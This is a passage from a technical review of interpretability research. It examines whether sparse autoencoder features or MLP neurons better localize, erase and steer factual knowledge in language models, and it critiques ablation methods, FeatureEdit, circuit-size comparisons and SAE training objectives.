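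The choice of features also favors large effects. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so a threshold based on the largest activation in any layer probably selects many late features. A late feature may only raise the probability of the word "Russian" just before the model produces it. Removing such a feature would block the answer without changing the stored fact.

Some of the strongest features may not concern the fact. Residual streams contain a few extremely large values, called massive activations, and dictionaries devote some features to them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the average effect of ablating each of the top 50 features, with and without massive-activation features in the ranking. Excluding them reduced the average effect by 87% in GPT-2, 45% in Gemma-2 2B and 16% in Gemma-2 9B. Such features could inflate the effect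 of features in the two models that Chen and colleagues studied, but they probably don't account for most of it.

### Damage from the reconstruction

A more serious problem is how Chen and colleagues remove a feature. They encode the activation vector with the SAE, set the chosen features to zero, decode the result and put the decoded vector into the model. As their appendix describes it, this procedure doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so $\Delta$Prob includes any damage from the reconstruction.

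Let $P_0$ be the answer's probability with the original vector, $P_R$ its probability with the full reconstruction, and $P_S$ its probability when the features in $S$ are also missing. Then

$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{P_0 - P_R}{P_0} + \frac{P_R - P_S}{P_0}$$

The first term is the loss from reconstruction alone, whichever features the experimenter chose, and neuron ablation has no such term. If reconstruction removed 40% of the probability, a $\Delta$Prob of 0.6 for one feature would leave 0.2 for the feature itself, the same as for a neuron. Chen and colleagues don't report $P_R$, so the split between the two terms is unknown. In Chaudhary and Geiger's tests, the damage from reconstruction alone varied widely between SAEs. If the selected features lie in several layers, each layer adds its own reconstruction error.

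It is also unclear which SAEs produced the results. The main text describes pre-trained Gemma Scope SAEs with JumpReLU, but an appendix lists settings for training SAEs with a sigmoid instead, for 100 epochs. The stated dictionary size is four times 9,216, or 36,864 features, whereas Gemma Scope's smaller dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses that smaller size to count 425,984 features across the 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B. The ablation formula also decodes with the transposed encoder matrix, although another formula in the paper has a separate decoder. Using the wrong matrix would make the reconstruction worse.

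The alternative is to subtract only the feature's own contribution, $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, from the original vector. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes sets of features this way, and Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the method to test single features on a large scale. They chose features tied to one word, such as "Paris", because removing one has an easily stated expected effect: it should lower the model's score (logit) for that word. To address the problem of unequal sizes, they compared each removal with that of a random feature from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's.

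Removing the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, across five models and three SAE families. Dictionary features therefore have effects that neither reconstruction damage nor the size of the change can explain.

But the effects were mostly small. For proper nouns, the average change in the logit was −0.07, and only 13% of the features changed it by more than 0.1 in either direction. If the other words' logits stay the same, a change of −0.07 lowers the odds of the word by about 7%, while the 60% drop in probability that Chen and colleagues report would require a change of about −1.4 for an answer that started at 50%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Cho and colleagues averaged over all positions where a feature was active and did not test factual questions, while Chen and colleagues took the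 strongest feature for each fact. Even so, the contrast is a reason to repeat the 60% measurement with the subtraction method.

Cho and colleagues also found that the effect of ablation depends on the SAE. They checked whether the word's rank, read from the same layer, stayed within twice its original value after the ablation. It did for 62% to 71% of features with Gemma Scope SAEs in the Gemma-2 models, and for 96% to 98% with Llama Scope SAEs, which suggests that other features in the Llama Scope SAEs carry much of the same information. The underlying models also differ, but comparisons of SAE types within one model found differences too. Results from Gemma Scope may not hold for other SAEs, because a feature that matters in one dictionary may have a near-substitute in another.

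The effect of removing a feature also depended heavily on its depth. In Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-3 1B, removing a late feature generally lowered the output logit more than removing an early one, but removing an early feature disrupted more of the layers that followed. This supports the worry about selecting features by raw activation.

### Activations that distinguish facts

Chen and colleagues attribute the stronger effects of features to their being less polysemantic than neurons. The evidence for this is good but limited to activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about a million features on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and compared these features with the model's MLP neurons. For 82% of a random sample of the features, no MLP neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's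 activation, so the SAE was not just recovering neurons.

Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. In a separate test of specificity, Claude 3 Opus rated the text that activated each unit from 0, if the text was irrelevant to the unit's supposed meaning, to 3, if the unit cleanly identified the text. Random features again scored higher than random neurons from the preceding layer. Chen and colleagues found the same on factual sentences, with a smaller model as the judge. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was about 0.6 for features and a quarter of that for neurons.

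None of these comparisons changes an activation. Templeton and colleagues did steer features, and made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge by raising one to ten times its maximum, but they did not steer neurons for comparison. Specificity is also only one of the two properties that an erasure needs. If a feature is active only when the text concerns the capital of France, removing it should do little harm elsewhere. But removing it can erase the fact under every phrasing only if the feature is also active whenever the text concerns that capital. Templeton and colleagues call this second property sensitivity, and say it was harder to measure.

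In a further test, Chen and colleagues chose five relations (position held, record label, official language, employer and location) and collected the features and neurons associated with them. They then gave the model sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share that belonged to these relations from 0% to 100%. If the features and neurons are specific to the five relations, their activations should be low at 0% and rise with the share.

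The mean activation of the features rose steadily. The neurons' mean was already well above zero at 0% and leveled off after 60%. Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons lack the separation that features show, but their own statistics suggest a difference of degree. The table gives the change in mean activation for each step, in standard deviations:

| Share of related facts | Features, 2B | Neurons, 2B | Features, 9B | Neurons, 9B |
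|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 1.25 | 2.27 | 0.62 | 2.53 |
| 20% to 40% | 5.29 | 3.14 | 4.77 | 1.33 |
| 40% to 60% | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.01 | 0.85 |
| 60% to 80% | 3.04 | −0.13 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| 80% to 100% | 1.61 | 0.56 | 3.97 | 0.77 |
| 0% to 100% | 11.43 | 6.87 | 12.18 | 5.00 |

End to end, features separate about twice as well as neurons. But neurons still separate clearly, by 5 to 7 standard deviations, and they did better than features on the first step in both models.

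The uneven steps are puzzling. If $\mu_1$ is a unit's average activation on related facts and $\mu_0$ its average on the others, then with a share $p$ of related facts the expected mean is

$$p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0$$

This is a straight line, so equal steps in the share should produce equal steps in the mean, and the entries in each column should be fairly similar. The first five entries in each column vary far too much to fit this pattern. Perhaps the set of units or the way the experiment sampled their activations also changed from step to step.

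The test also favors features because of how they were selected. Features were selected for being highly active on related facts, which is the same property the test measures, while neurons were selected for their estimated influence on the answer. And since the five relations form one group, a feature that was active on all of them would pass as easily as five features that each tracked one. The test therefore doesn't show that any feature distinguishes a country's official language from its location.

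### FeatureEdit

Because a dictionary feature has no weights of its own in the model, Chen and colleagues' method for permanent erasure, FeatureEdit, translates features into positions in the down-projection $W_F$. It has four steps:

1. Select the features for the fact to be erased, using the activation threshold described earlier.
2. For each selected feature $i$, make a list $\mathbf{p}^i$ with a 1 for that feature and 0 for every other, and decode it: $\mathbf{h}^i = W_e^{\top}\mathbf{p}^i$. The result is the feature's direction, with one entry for each MLP neuron.
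3. Keep the entries whose absolute value exceeds 0.1.
4. Set the weights of $W_F$ at the corresponding positions to zero.

If a feature's direction over three neurons were (0.8, 0.05, −0.6), the edit would set weights belonging to the first and third neurons to zero and ignore the second. In a real layer with 9,216 neurons, a direction of length 1 has a typical entry of about 0.01, so the threshold keeps only unusually large entries. Since the squares of the entries add up to 1, fewer than 100 neurons per feature can pass.

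For comparison, the neuron method zeroes the whole column of $W_F$ for each selected neuron, as Dai and colleagues did.

The test needed facts that the model would know and that nobody would miss. Chen and colleagues generated 1,500 invented ones, divided equally among phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, with six phrasings each ("Casey Thompson's phone number is", "How can I reach Casey Thompson by phone?"). They trained the models on these facts and then tried to erase them. The approximate results were:

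| Measure | FeatureEdit | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the model no longer answers the private question | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Generalization: nor does it answer other phrasings | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Locality: it answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The gap in generalization matters most in practice. The model still revealed the private information in response to about three quarters of the reworded questions after the neuron edit, and about 30% after FeatureEdit, which is still a high rate for information as sensitive as a phone number.

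Chen and colleagues point out that FeatureEdit can change single weights, while the neuron method removes entire columns. Finer edits should do less damage however the weights are chosen, so the locality and perplexity results don't isolate the value of features. A matched test would zero the same number of weights under both methods. But finer edits can't explain why FeatureEdit also erased more. If it changed fewer weights, the ones chosen using features must have been more relevant.

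It is hard to work out from the formulas how many weights FeatureEdit changed, and only the researchers' code could show which ones they zeroed. The method identifies a single weight by its row and column in $W_F$, and it uses the feature's index as the row. But in Gemma-2 2B, $W_F$ has 2,304 rows and the dictionary has 36,864 features, so most feature indices have no matching row. The formula for the last step names only a layer and a column, which would mean that FeatureEdit removes whole columns too. The researchers also say they edited with features of the residual stream, whose directions have one entry per residual coordinate, not one per neuron.

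On any reading, the method gives up much of what makes a feature a direction. To remove a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 from what the down-projection reads, one could replace the matrix with

$$W_F' = W_F\,(I - \mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^{\top})$$

The block would then ignore the part of the neuron activations that lies along $\mathbf{d}$ and respond normally to the rest. FeatureEdit instead lists only the largest entries of $\mathbf{d}$ and discards their signs and relative sizes. It uses features to choose weights that belong to neurons. Chen and colleagues call this mapping from features to weights suboptimal.

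The neurons' scores are so poor that they need explaining. After the neuron edit, the models failed about 80% of unrelated questions but still answered most of the reworded private ones, which is strange for an edit meant to erase the private facts. In the same researchers' earlier experiments on Llama3-8B, even the most damaging neuron edit left half of the unrelated answers intact. Those experiments used another model and ordinary facts, so the numbers needn't agree, but a better-tuned neuron method might have closed much of the gap in locality. Locality here is also an absolute score, so without the unedited model's score we can't tell how many of the failures the edit caused.

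The invented facts raise a separate doubt because the models learned them in extra training, while the dictionaries, if they are Gemma Scope's, were trained on the models before that. No feature in such a dictionary could stand for Casey Thompson's phone number. The selected features probably represent more general things, such as phone numbers or the name Casey. Removing a phone-number feature would erase this fact under every phrasing, but it would also erase everyone else's phone number. The locality measure would not detect that wider loss if its unrelated questions were about other subjects.

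The dataset could have tested whether erasing one fact about a person leaves other facts about that person intact. It builds names from 30 first names and 30 last names, which allows only 900 people for 1,500 facts, so some people must have more than one entry. Chen and colleagues could have erased one person's phone number and checked that the model still knew the same person's email address, but they report no such check. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that choosing weights with the help of features erased these facts more thoroughly than one particular neuron method and did less damage to the rest of the model.

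### Suppressing a concept by degrees

Both methods just described switch a unit off completely, but a unit that is active for several concepts may still distinguish them by how strongly it responds. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether an intervention that uses these differences works better on features than on neurons. Their neurons are residual coordinates after the last transformer block. Their concepts are classes rather than facts, and include parts of speech, types of named entity, emotions, and the topics of news stories and encyclopedia entries. The study is relevant here because they measured both how well the intervention removed the target class and how much it damaged the others.

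They first scored how well each unit separates the classes. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activation on class $i$, $\bar f$ the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the unit responds identically to every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. In Gemma-2 2B, the average score for encyclopedia topics was 0.41 for coordinates and 0.68 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. The SAE also scored higher on the other four datasets. Part of the gap may come from a rule that gives a unit a score of 1 if it is active for only one class. A rarely active feature can meet that condition by chance, but a coordinate can't because it is active on every input.

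Their intervention, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates how likely it is that an activation $x$ came from the target class $c$, and shrinks the activation accordingly:

$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_i f_i(x)}, \qquad \tilde{x} = \big(1 - \pi_c(x)\big)\,x$$

If a value is four times as likely under the target class as under all the others together, $\pi_c$ is 0.8 and the unit keeps a fifth of its activation. Values far from the target's usual range do not change. The table compares APP with setting the most relevant units to zero. Each cell shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, first on the target class and then on the other classes.

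| Dataset | Coordinates, APP | Features, APP | Coordinates, zeroed | Features, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 28 / 5 | 58 / 28 | 71 / 59 | 68 / 68 |
| News topics | 36 / 1 | 62 / 2 | 28 / 19 | 67 / 7 |
| Emotions | 7 / 2 | 27 / 4 | 13 / 9 | 42 / 30 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 13 / 1 | 41 / 1 | 36 / 19 | 41 / 14 |
| Named entities | 9 / 1 | 54 / 3 | 26 / 13 | 55 / 17 |

APP removed much more of the target when it acted on features than on neurons. It also did slightly more damage to the other classes in most datasets, and much more for parts of speech. But in every dataset except parts of speech, APP on features removed more of the target than zeroing coordinates did and harmed the other classes less, which suggests that APP was not simply stronger on features. Fereidouni and colleagues score each method by subtracting the loss on the other classes from the loss on the target,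 and they compute a second score the same way from the model's confidence in the right answer. Across four SAEs, five datasets and both scores, APP did better on features in 38 of 40 comparisons, and AURA, another partial method, did better on features in all 40.

With complete zeroing, features won only 19 of the 40 comparisons, 15 of 20 on accuracy but 4 of 20 on confidence. Zeroing the features for a news topic lowered accuracy by 67 points on that topic and by 7 on the others, but the probability assigned to the right answer fell by 43 points on both. The model still ranked the right topic first on most other stories, but it had lost nearly all its confidence. Chen and colleagues' $\Delta$Prob measures only the loss on the target, so a large value can occur alongside equally large losses on everything else.

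In some models, partially suppressing features raises perplexity more than partially suppressing coordinates. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, APP was again more selective on features in most comparisons. But it raised perplexity by 7.1 on the part-of-speech data, compared with 0.3 for coordinates, and by 3.4 on named entities, compared with 0.04. In Gemma-2 2B, the increases were below 1 for both kinds of unit.

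These experiments support features more strongly than the ablations do, although they come from single runs and compare four SAEs with the same set of coordinate results. The findings don't carry over directly to facts about Paris. Fereidouni and colleagues intervened just before the model's output, at the token where it names the class, so they may have suppressed the word "noun" more than the concept. They also used labeled examples of every class to decide how much to shrink each activation. The classes in each dataset are alternatives, such as sports and business, whereas Paris has both a country and a language, and the model may draw on both when it reads the city's name.

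## Does the answer depend on which neurons are tested?

Residual coordinates performed about as well as dictionary features in the patching experiments, while MLP neurons did much worse than features when Chen and colleagues erased facts. Those experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the kind of neuron caused the different results. Research on circuits offers a closer comparison, because two groups ran nearly the same test on different kinds of neuron and only one found a large advantage for features. The test concerns grammar, but the second group also traced how a model answers a factual question about Dallas.

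### Feature circuits and neuron circuits in 2024

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked how many parts of a model are needed to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Pythia-70M, a very small language model, pairs of sentence openings that differ only in grammatical number, such as "The parent" and "The parents". In harder versions, other words come between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

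They used integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, to estimate how much each unit affects the choice of verb. They kept the units with the largest estimated effects as the circuit $C$ and set all the others to their average values. If $m(C)$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb in that state, $m(M)$ its preference when intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ its preference with every unit ablated, then

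$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside $C$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Fewer than 100 features were enough for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. In the reverse test, ablating a few features from the circuit destroyed the model's performance, but it took ablating hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

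The feature count somewhat favors features over neurons. The SAEs missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues included the reconstruction errors in the circuit, counting each as one unit although it is a whole vector. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits without the errors. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing errors from the attention and MLP blocks did less harm.

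The choice of neurons matters more here. Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any coordinate of the model's vectors, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". Their neurons are coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, the same kinds of vector they trained the SAEs on, so none is an MLP neuron in the sense used here.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separability. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, and then tried to remove its reliance on gender. The table shows how often the classifier's output matched each attribute on balanced data, where a score of 50 for gender means that the output no longer depends on it:

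| Units removed | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 |
| Gender-related neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Gender-related features | 88.5 | 54.3 |

Features separated the two attributes much better than these neurons did. This result is better evidence for features than circuit size is, because the test measured both what the removal changed and what it preserved. But the test concerned a classifier's use of a biography, not a model's recall of facts, and the neurons were again coordinates.

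### One step back in the MLP block

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs per task to select units and 40 to evaluate them. Like Marks and colleagues, they compared coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream with SAE features of the same vectors, but they also tested the MLP neurons. Using these neurons, which are the inputs to the down-projection, instead of its outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

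A circuit of neurons can be smaller than a circuit of output coordinates, even though each MLP block in the model has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. This is because a single neuron can write to all of those coordinates. If a plural subject activated one important neuron, a neuron circuit would need only that neuron, while a circuit of output coordinates might need thousands of coordinates to pass on the same signal.

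The choice of axes can change how many units are needed to account for the total score. Gradient methods score a unit by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which measures the effect of a small change in that activation. Suppose two neurons have activations $(4, 0)$ and gradients $(1, 0)$. Their scores are 4 and 0, so one neuron is enough. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the activations become about $(2.83, 2.83)$ and the gradients about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Each coordinate now scores 2. The total is still 4, but we need both coordinates to account for it.

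Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP neurons work better because they form a privileged basis, which makes training more likely to align useful quantities with single neurons. The scores fit this explanation. Those of neurons were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total. Important neurons also appeared throughout the model, whereas important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

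These patterns don't establish the explanation, because the down-projection compresses the activations from 14,336 numbers to 4,096 as well as rotating them. A sharper test would score random directions in the space of MLP activations, which should require much larger circuits if the neurons' own axes are special.

The same hundredfold difference appeared in Gemma-2 2B, and Gemma-2 9B showed a similar pattern. In Gemma-2 2B, increasing the SAE's dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features hardly changed the size of the feature circuits. MLP neurons also kept their advantage over the other coordinates when the researchers selected units from single sentences instead of contrasting pairs.

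### RelP: a different way to find the neurons

With integrated gradients, MLP neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with relevance patching (RelP). Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed the same method at the same time and described it in *RelP* (2025).

To measure a unit's effect exactly, an experimenter has to patch it and rerun the model, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of units. Gradients give estimates for all of them at once. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes in this experiment, while RelP needs only one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, because it treats some of the model's operations as linear:

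- In attention, it freezes the weights that determine how much each position contributes, so only the information being moved can vary.
- In normalization, it freezes the number by which the model divides each vector.
- Llama's nonlinearity is $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,s(z)$, where $s(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP freezes $s(z)$, which leaves $z$ times a constant.

One multiplication remains. An MLP neuron in Llama is $h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are both weighted sums of the block's input. After the freezing step, it becomes

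$$h = s\,g\,u$$

The usual score for an input is the input times its gradient. Here, the path through $g$ receives $g \cdot (s\,u) = h$, and the path through $u$ receives $u \cdot (s\,g) = h$. Together they receive $2h$, twice the activation that they are supposed to explain, and the error would double again at every MLP block on the way back. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. The final score for a unit $v$ is

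$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the original and contrasting sentences, and $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the verb preference in the linearized model.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as features from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across its 32 layers. The linear approximation can't have inflated these results, because the researchers used it only to select neurons, which they then tested in the original model.

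RelP isn't always better than a plain gradient. When Jafari, Eberle and colleagues compared the two on a name-prediction task in models from four families, RelP's estimates were closer to the effects of real patches, especially in the residual stream and MLP outputs. But when Arora and colleagues used RelP to select whole attention heads and MLP blocks, its average error over five tasks was 0.08, the same as the best plain-gradient method's.

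In the agreement test, RelP helped MLP neurons catch up with features. It improved features from the MLP-output SAEs only slightly and did not improve those from the residual-stream SAEs. Part of the features' earlier lead therefore came from how researchers selected neurons. This also weakens the comparison by Chen and colleagues in *The Knowledge Microscope*, because they selected neurons with a variant of integrated gradients and may have missed better ones.

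The mechanism is more complex than the figure of 200 neurons suggests. The test ablated only MLP neurons outside the circuit and left attention running, so the 200 neurons don't do the whole task. The connections between neurons are also much less sparse. The top 1,000 neurons can have up to 500,000 connections per example, and a circuit built from them needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

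### From Dallas to Austin

The task in these experiments that most resembles factual recall is answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model may first have to work out that Dallas is in Texas. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced such intermediate steps using features from cross-layer transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of MLP blocks from a sparse set of features. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trace the same steps using MLP neurons, without a learned dictionary.

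They wrote 50 questions of this kind for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each question they used RelP to attribute the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of it. They also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. The Dallas question left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 by hand whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

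| Group | Neurons | Examples from their descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | "state" in several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes, to the capital of another state |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" | Yes |
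| Say Austin | 3 | One covers words ending in "un" | Yes |

Steering a group meant multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Zero ablates the neurons, a negative number reverses their activations, and a number above 1 strengthens them. The table reports the result for one chosen multiplier per group. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons represented the intermediate step. The other changes also fitted the groups' supposed roles. Steering the State group did not change the top answer, perhaps because "the capital" and "Dallas" were enough for the model to infer the question.

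The descriptions suggest that some of these neurons are less specific than their group names. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, so steering it might also affect questions about Houston. Some neurons have different meanings when their activation is positive and when it is negative. In the grammar experiment, negative values of one neuron in layer 19 marked plural subjects in English, while positive values seemed to mark Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which compares MLP neurons with transcoder features on 100 capital-city prompts, therefore describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A binary mask that copies a neuron can't separate its two meanings.

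Choosing the groups by hand is another weakness. A researcher who expects the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin can find descriptions that match it among 257 candidates. *ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers, replaced this manual step with automatic clustering of neurons by their roles in the circuit. One of its clusters for the Dallas question, labeled "Dallas Texas", combines the city and the state, which the hand-picked groups had kept separate.

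Arora and colleagues then used all 50 questions to test neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest attribution in the "Say a capital" group. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. Changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in most questions.

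This is impressive control for a single neuron, and it works for many cities, unlike a patch fitted to one pair. But the neuron seems to determine which kind of answer the model gives, rather than change the model's stored facts about Dallas, since "Texas" is still the correct state. An intervention that moved Dallas to California would have to make the model answer "Sacramento" to this question and "California" when asked about the state. Scaling the neuron does neither. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a similar role for MLP neurons, in which they select an attribute rather than store its value.

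The informal forum post *do we need sparsity afterall*, which patched neurons between Dallas and San Francisco, also reports a steering test. Steering the 100 top-ranked neurons moved the model's scores by about 11 points and flipped its prediction, while steering random neurons moved them by 0.05. This somewhat supports the claim that a small share of MLP neurons can control an answer, but it doesn't show what else changed.

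### Small circuits and separate facts

A set of neurons is *sparse* if it contains few of the available neurons, and *causally effective* if changing it changes the answer. Neither property makes the set *separable*, which requires a way to change one fact through the neurons while leaving another fixed.

In the imaginary model that computes the country from the sum of two activations and the language from their difference, the circuits are small and effective, but copying single activations can't separate the facts. Facts can also be separable when their circuits are large. If the country depended on the summed activations of 1,000 neurons and the language on those of another 1,000, copying the first 1,000 activations from Tokyo to Paris would change the country and leave the language unchanged. Sparsity doesn't guarantee an effect either, since the State group in the Dallas experiment was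 small but did not change the top answer.

The agreement test measures only the first two properties. It changes grammatical number and checks which verb the model prefers, with no second attribute to preserve. A test of separability could check whether the patch that makes a verb plural also changes its tense. Grammatical number may also be unusually easy to localize, since it has only two values in English and affects a large share of sentences, while a fact about one city affects few. Arora and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of their capital-city circuits, so the finding that 200 neurons match SAE features applies only to grammar.

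In their addition experiment, they gave the model 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose attribution scores identified the last digit of the answer. For a given digit, they calculated how often a neuron scored higher on a random sum ending in that digit than on a random sum ending in another. A neuron whose scores were unrelated to the digit would do so 50% of the time. The figure for one neuron was 99.9% for answers ending in 1. For another, it was 90% for answers ending in 8 and 87% for answers ending in 9. These figures are based on estimates of influence, not interventions, but they suggest that some neurons are selective while others contribute to several answers.

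Ernst and colleagues found more extensive overlap in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, their July 2026 study of entries of attention-head outputs. Two of their 12 tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the company behind a product, involve facts. Both belong to a group of six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. Given only an input such as "Ecuador", with no instruction or example, the three models averaged 1% to 4% accuracy on this group. Changing 64 entries at the last token raised the average to between 86% and 89%.

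They also compared their method with function vectors, which add a single direction to the whole residual stream. Even at the best layer for each task, function vectors averaged 57% in Llama 3.2 and 33% in Qwen 3. A small set of individual units can work better than a direction across all of them. But part of the advantage comes from optimization. Choosing the 64 entries with the largest predicted effects and scaling them all together gave only 66% in Llama and 53% in Qwen.

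For a given task, Ernst and colleagues add the same numbers to the selected entries on every prompt, whether the country is Ecuador or Japan. Because the same numbers can't specify a different capital for each country, they must cause the model to retrieve capitals it already knows, much as neuron 8079 affects whether it names a capital or a state. These interventions therefore don't edit facts. The study doesn't replace Quito with another city or check whether doing so changes the model's answer about Ecuador's language.

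Ernst and colleagues also steered Gemma-2 9B toward concepts described in short phrases, changing 256 entries for each. This worked well for 150 text-related concepts, and 81 entries appeared in more than 80% of those interventions. Much of each sparse intervention was therefore common to unrelated concepts. The remaining entries were partly specific to the concept, because interventions for similar concepts shared more entries than interventions for different ones.

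None of the patching comparisons on cities described earlier copied MLP neurons, so their low scores for residual coordinates don't show that MLP neurons would also score low. Nor do small grammar circuits show that MLP neurons would score higher. A direct test would copy MLP neuron activations from San Francisco prompts into Dallas prompts that ask for the city's state or football team. It would probably need to copy neurons from several layers together, since those that Arora and colleagues found are spread throughout the model. For a fair comparison, the dictionary features should come from the same MLP blocks, and the same training procedure should be used to select which neurons and features to copy.

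## Why do dictionary features fall short of directions trained for the task?

In every model where researchers patched facts about cities, directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) separated the facts better than dictionary features did. Dictionary features are also directions in activation space, so the difference must come from how researchers find and choose directions. SAE training could produce a poor set of directions. The comparison may also favor DAS, because researchers train it on the same kind of counterfactual answers that the benchmarks score.

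### Lost information and merged facts

An SAE's training loss penalizes the squared distance between an activation vector and its reconstruction. Leaving out a fact that accounts for little of the vector's squared length therefore adds little to the loss, even if the model's answers depend heavily on that fact. If the language spoken in Paris accounted for 1% of the squared length, an SAE could leave it out and still reproduce the other 99%. Copying dictionary features from Tokyo to Paris then couldn't change the language, because no feature would encode it.

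Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether this happens in indirect object identification, the task described earlier in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary as the person who receives John's drink. First they replaced the outputs of the relevant attention heads with SAE reconstructions. Then they replaced the outputs with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the model still favors the right name in the second test, the error must contain information the task needs. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

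Some of the error may come from the encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that an encoder uses one shared function to compute feature activations for every input. This can be less accurate than searching for the best combination of features for each input, so a dictionary may contain a suitable direction that the encoder fails to use.

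Reconstruction error can't fully explain the gap. When Mueller and colleagues added the error back after each patch in *MIB*, SAE features still scored 7 to 13 points below DAS on the city task.

The sparsity term causes a different problem, because it can reward an SAE for merging facts. Suppose the vector above a city's name is the sum of a country direction and a language direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE can use two features, "France" and "French", each with an activation of 1. Or it can use a single "France and French" feature that points halfway between them, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. Both options reproduce the vector exactly, but their sparsity penalties differ:

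$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda, \qquad \lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$$

The loss therefore favors the merged feature, and copying that feature changes both facts. Training a top-k SAE similarly favors the merged feature, because it uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

The size of the dictionary limits merging. With 50 countries and 30 languages, separate features take up 80 entries. Merged features would need up to 1,500 if countries and languages combined freely, but real cities have only a few of those combinations. Merging therefore takes the fewest features when facts are strongly correlated, which is also when they are hardest to separate. For their task, Makelov and colleagues describe the extreme case of a dictionary with about 100,000 features, one for each combination of names and word order. It could represent every sentence almost perfectly with one active feature, but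 it would not separate the names from each other or from the word order.

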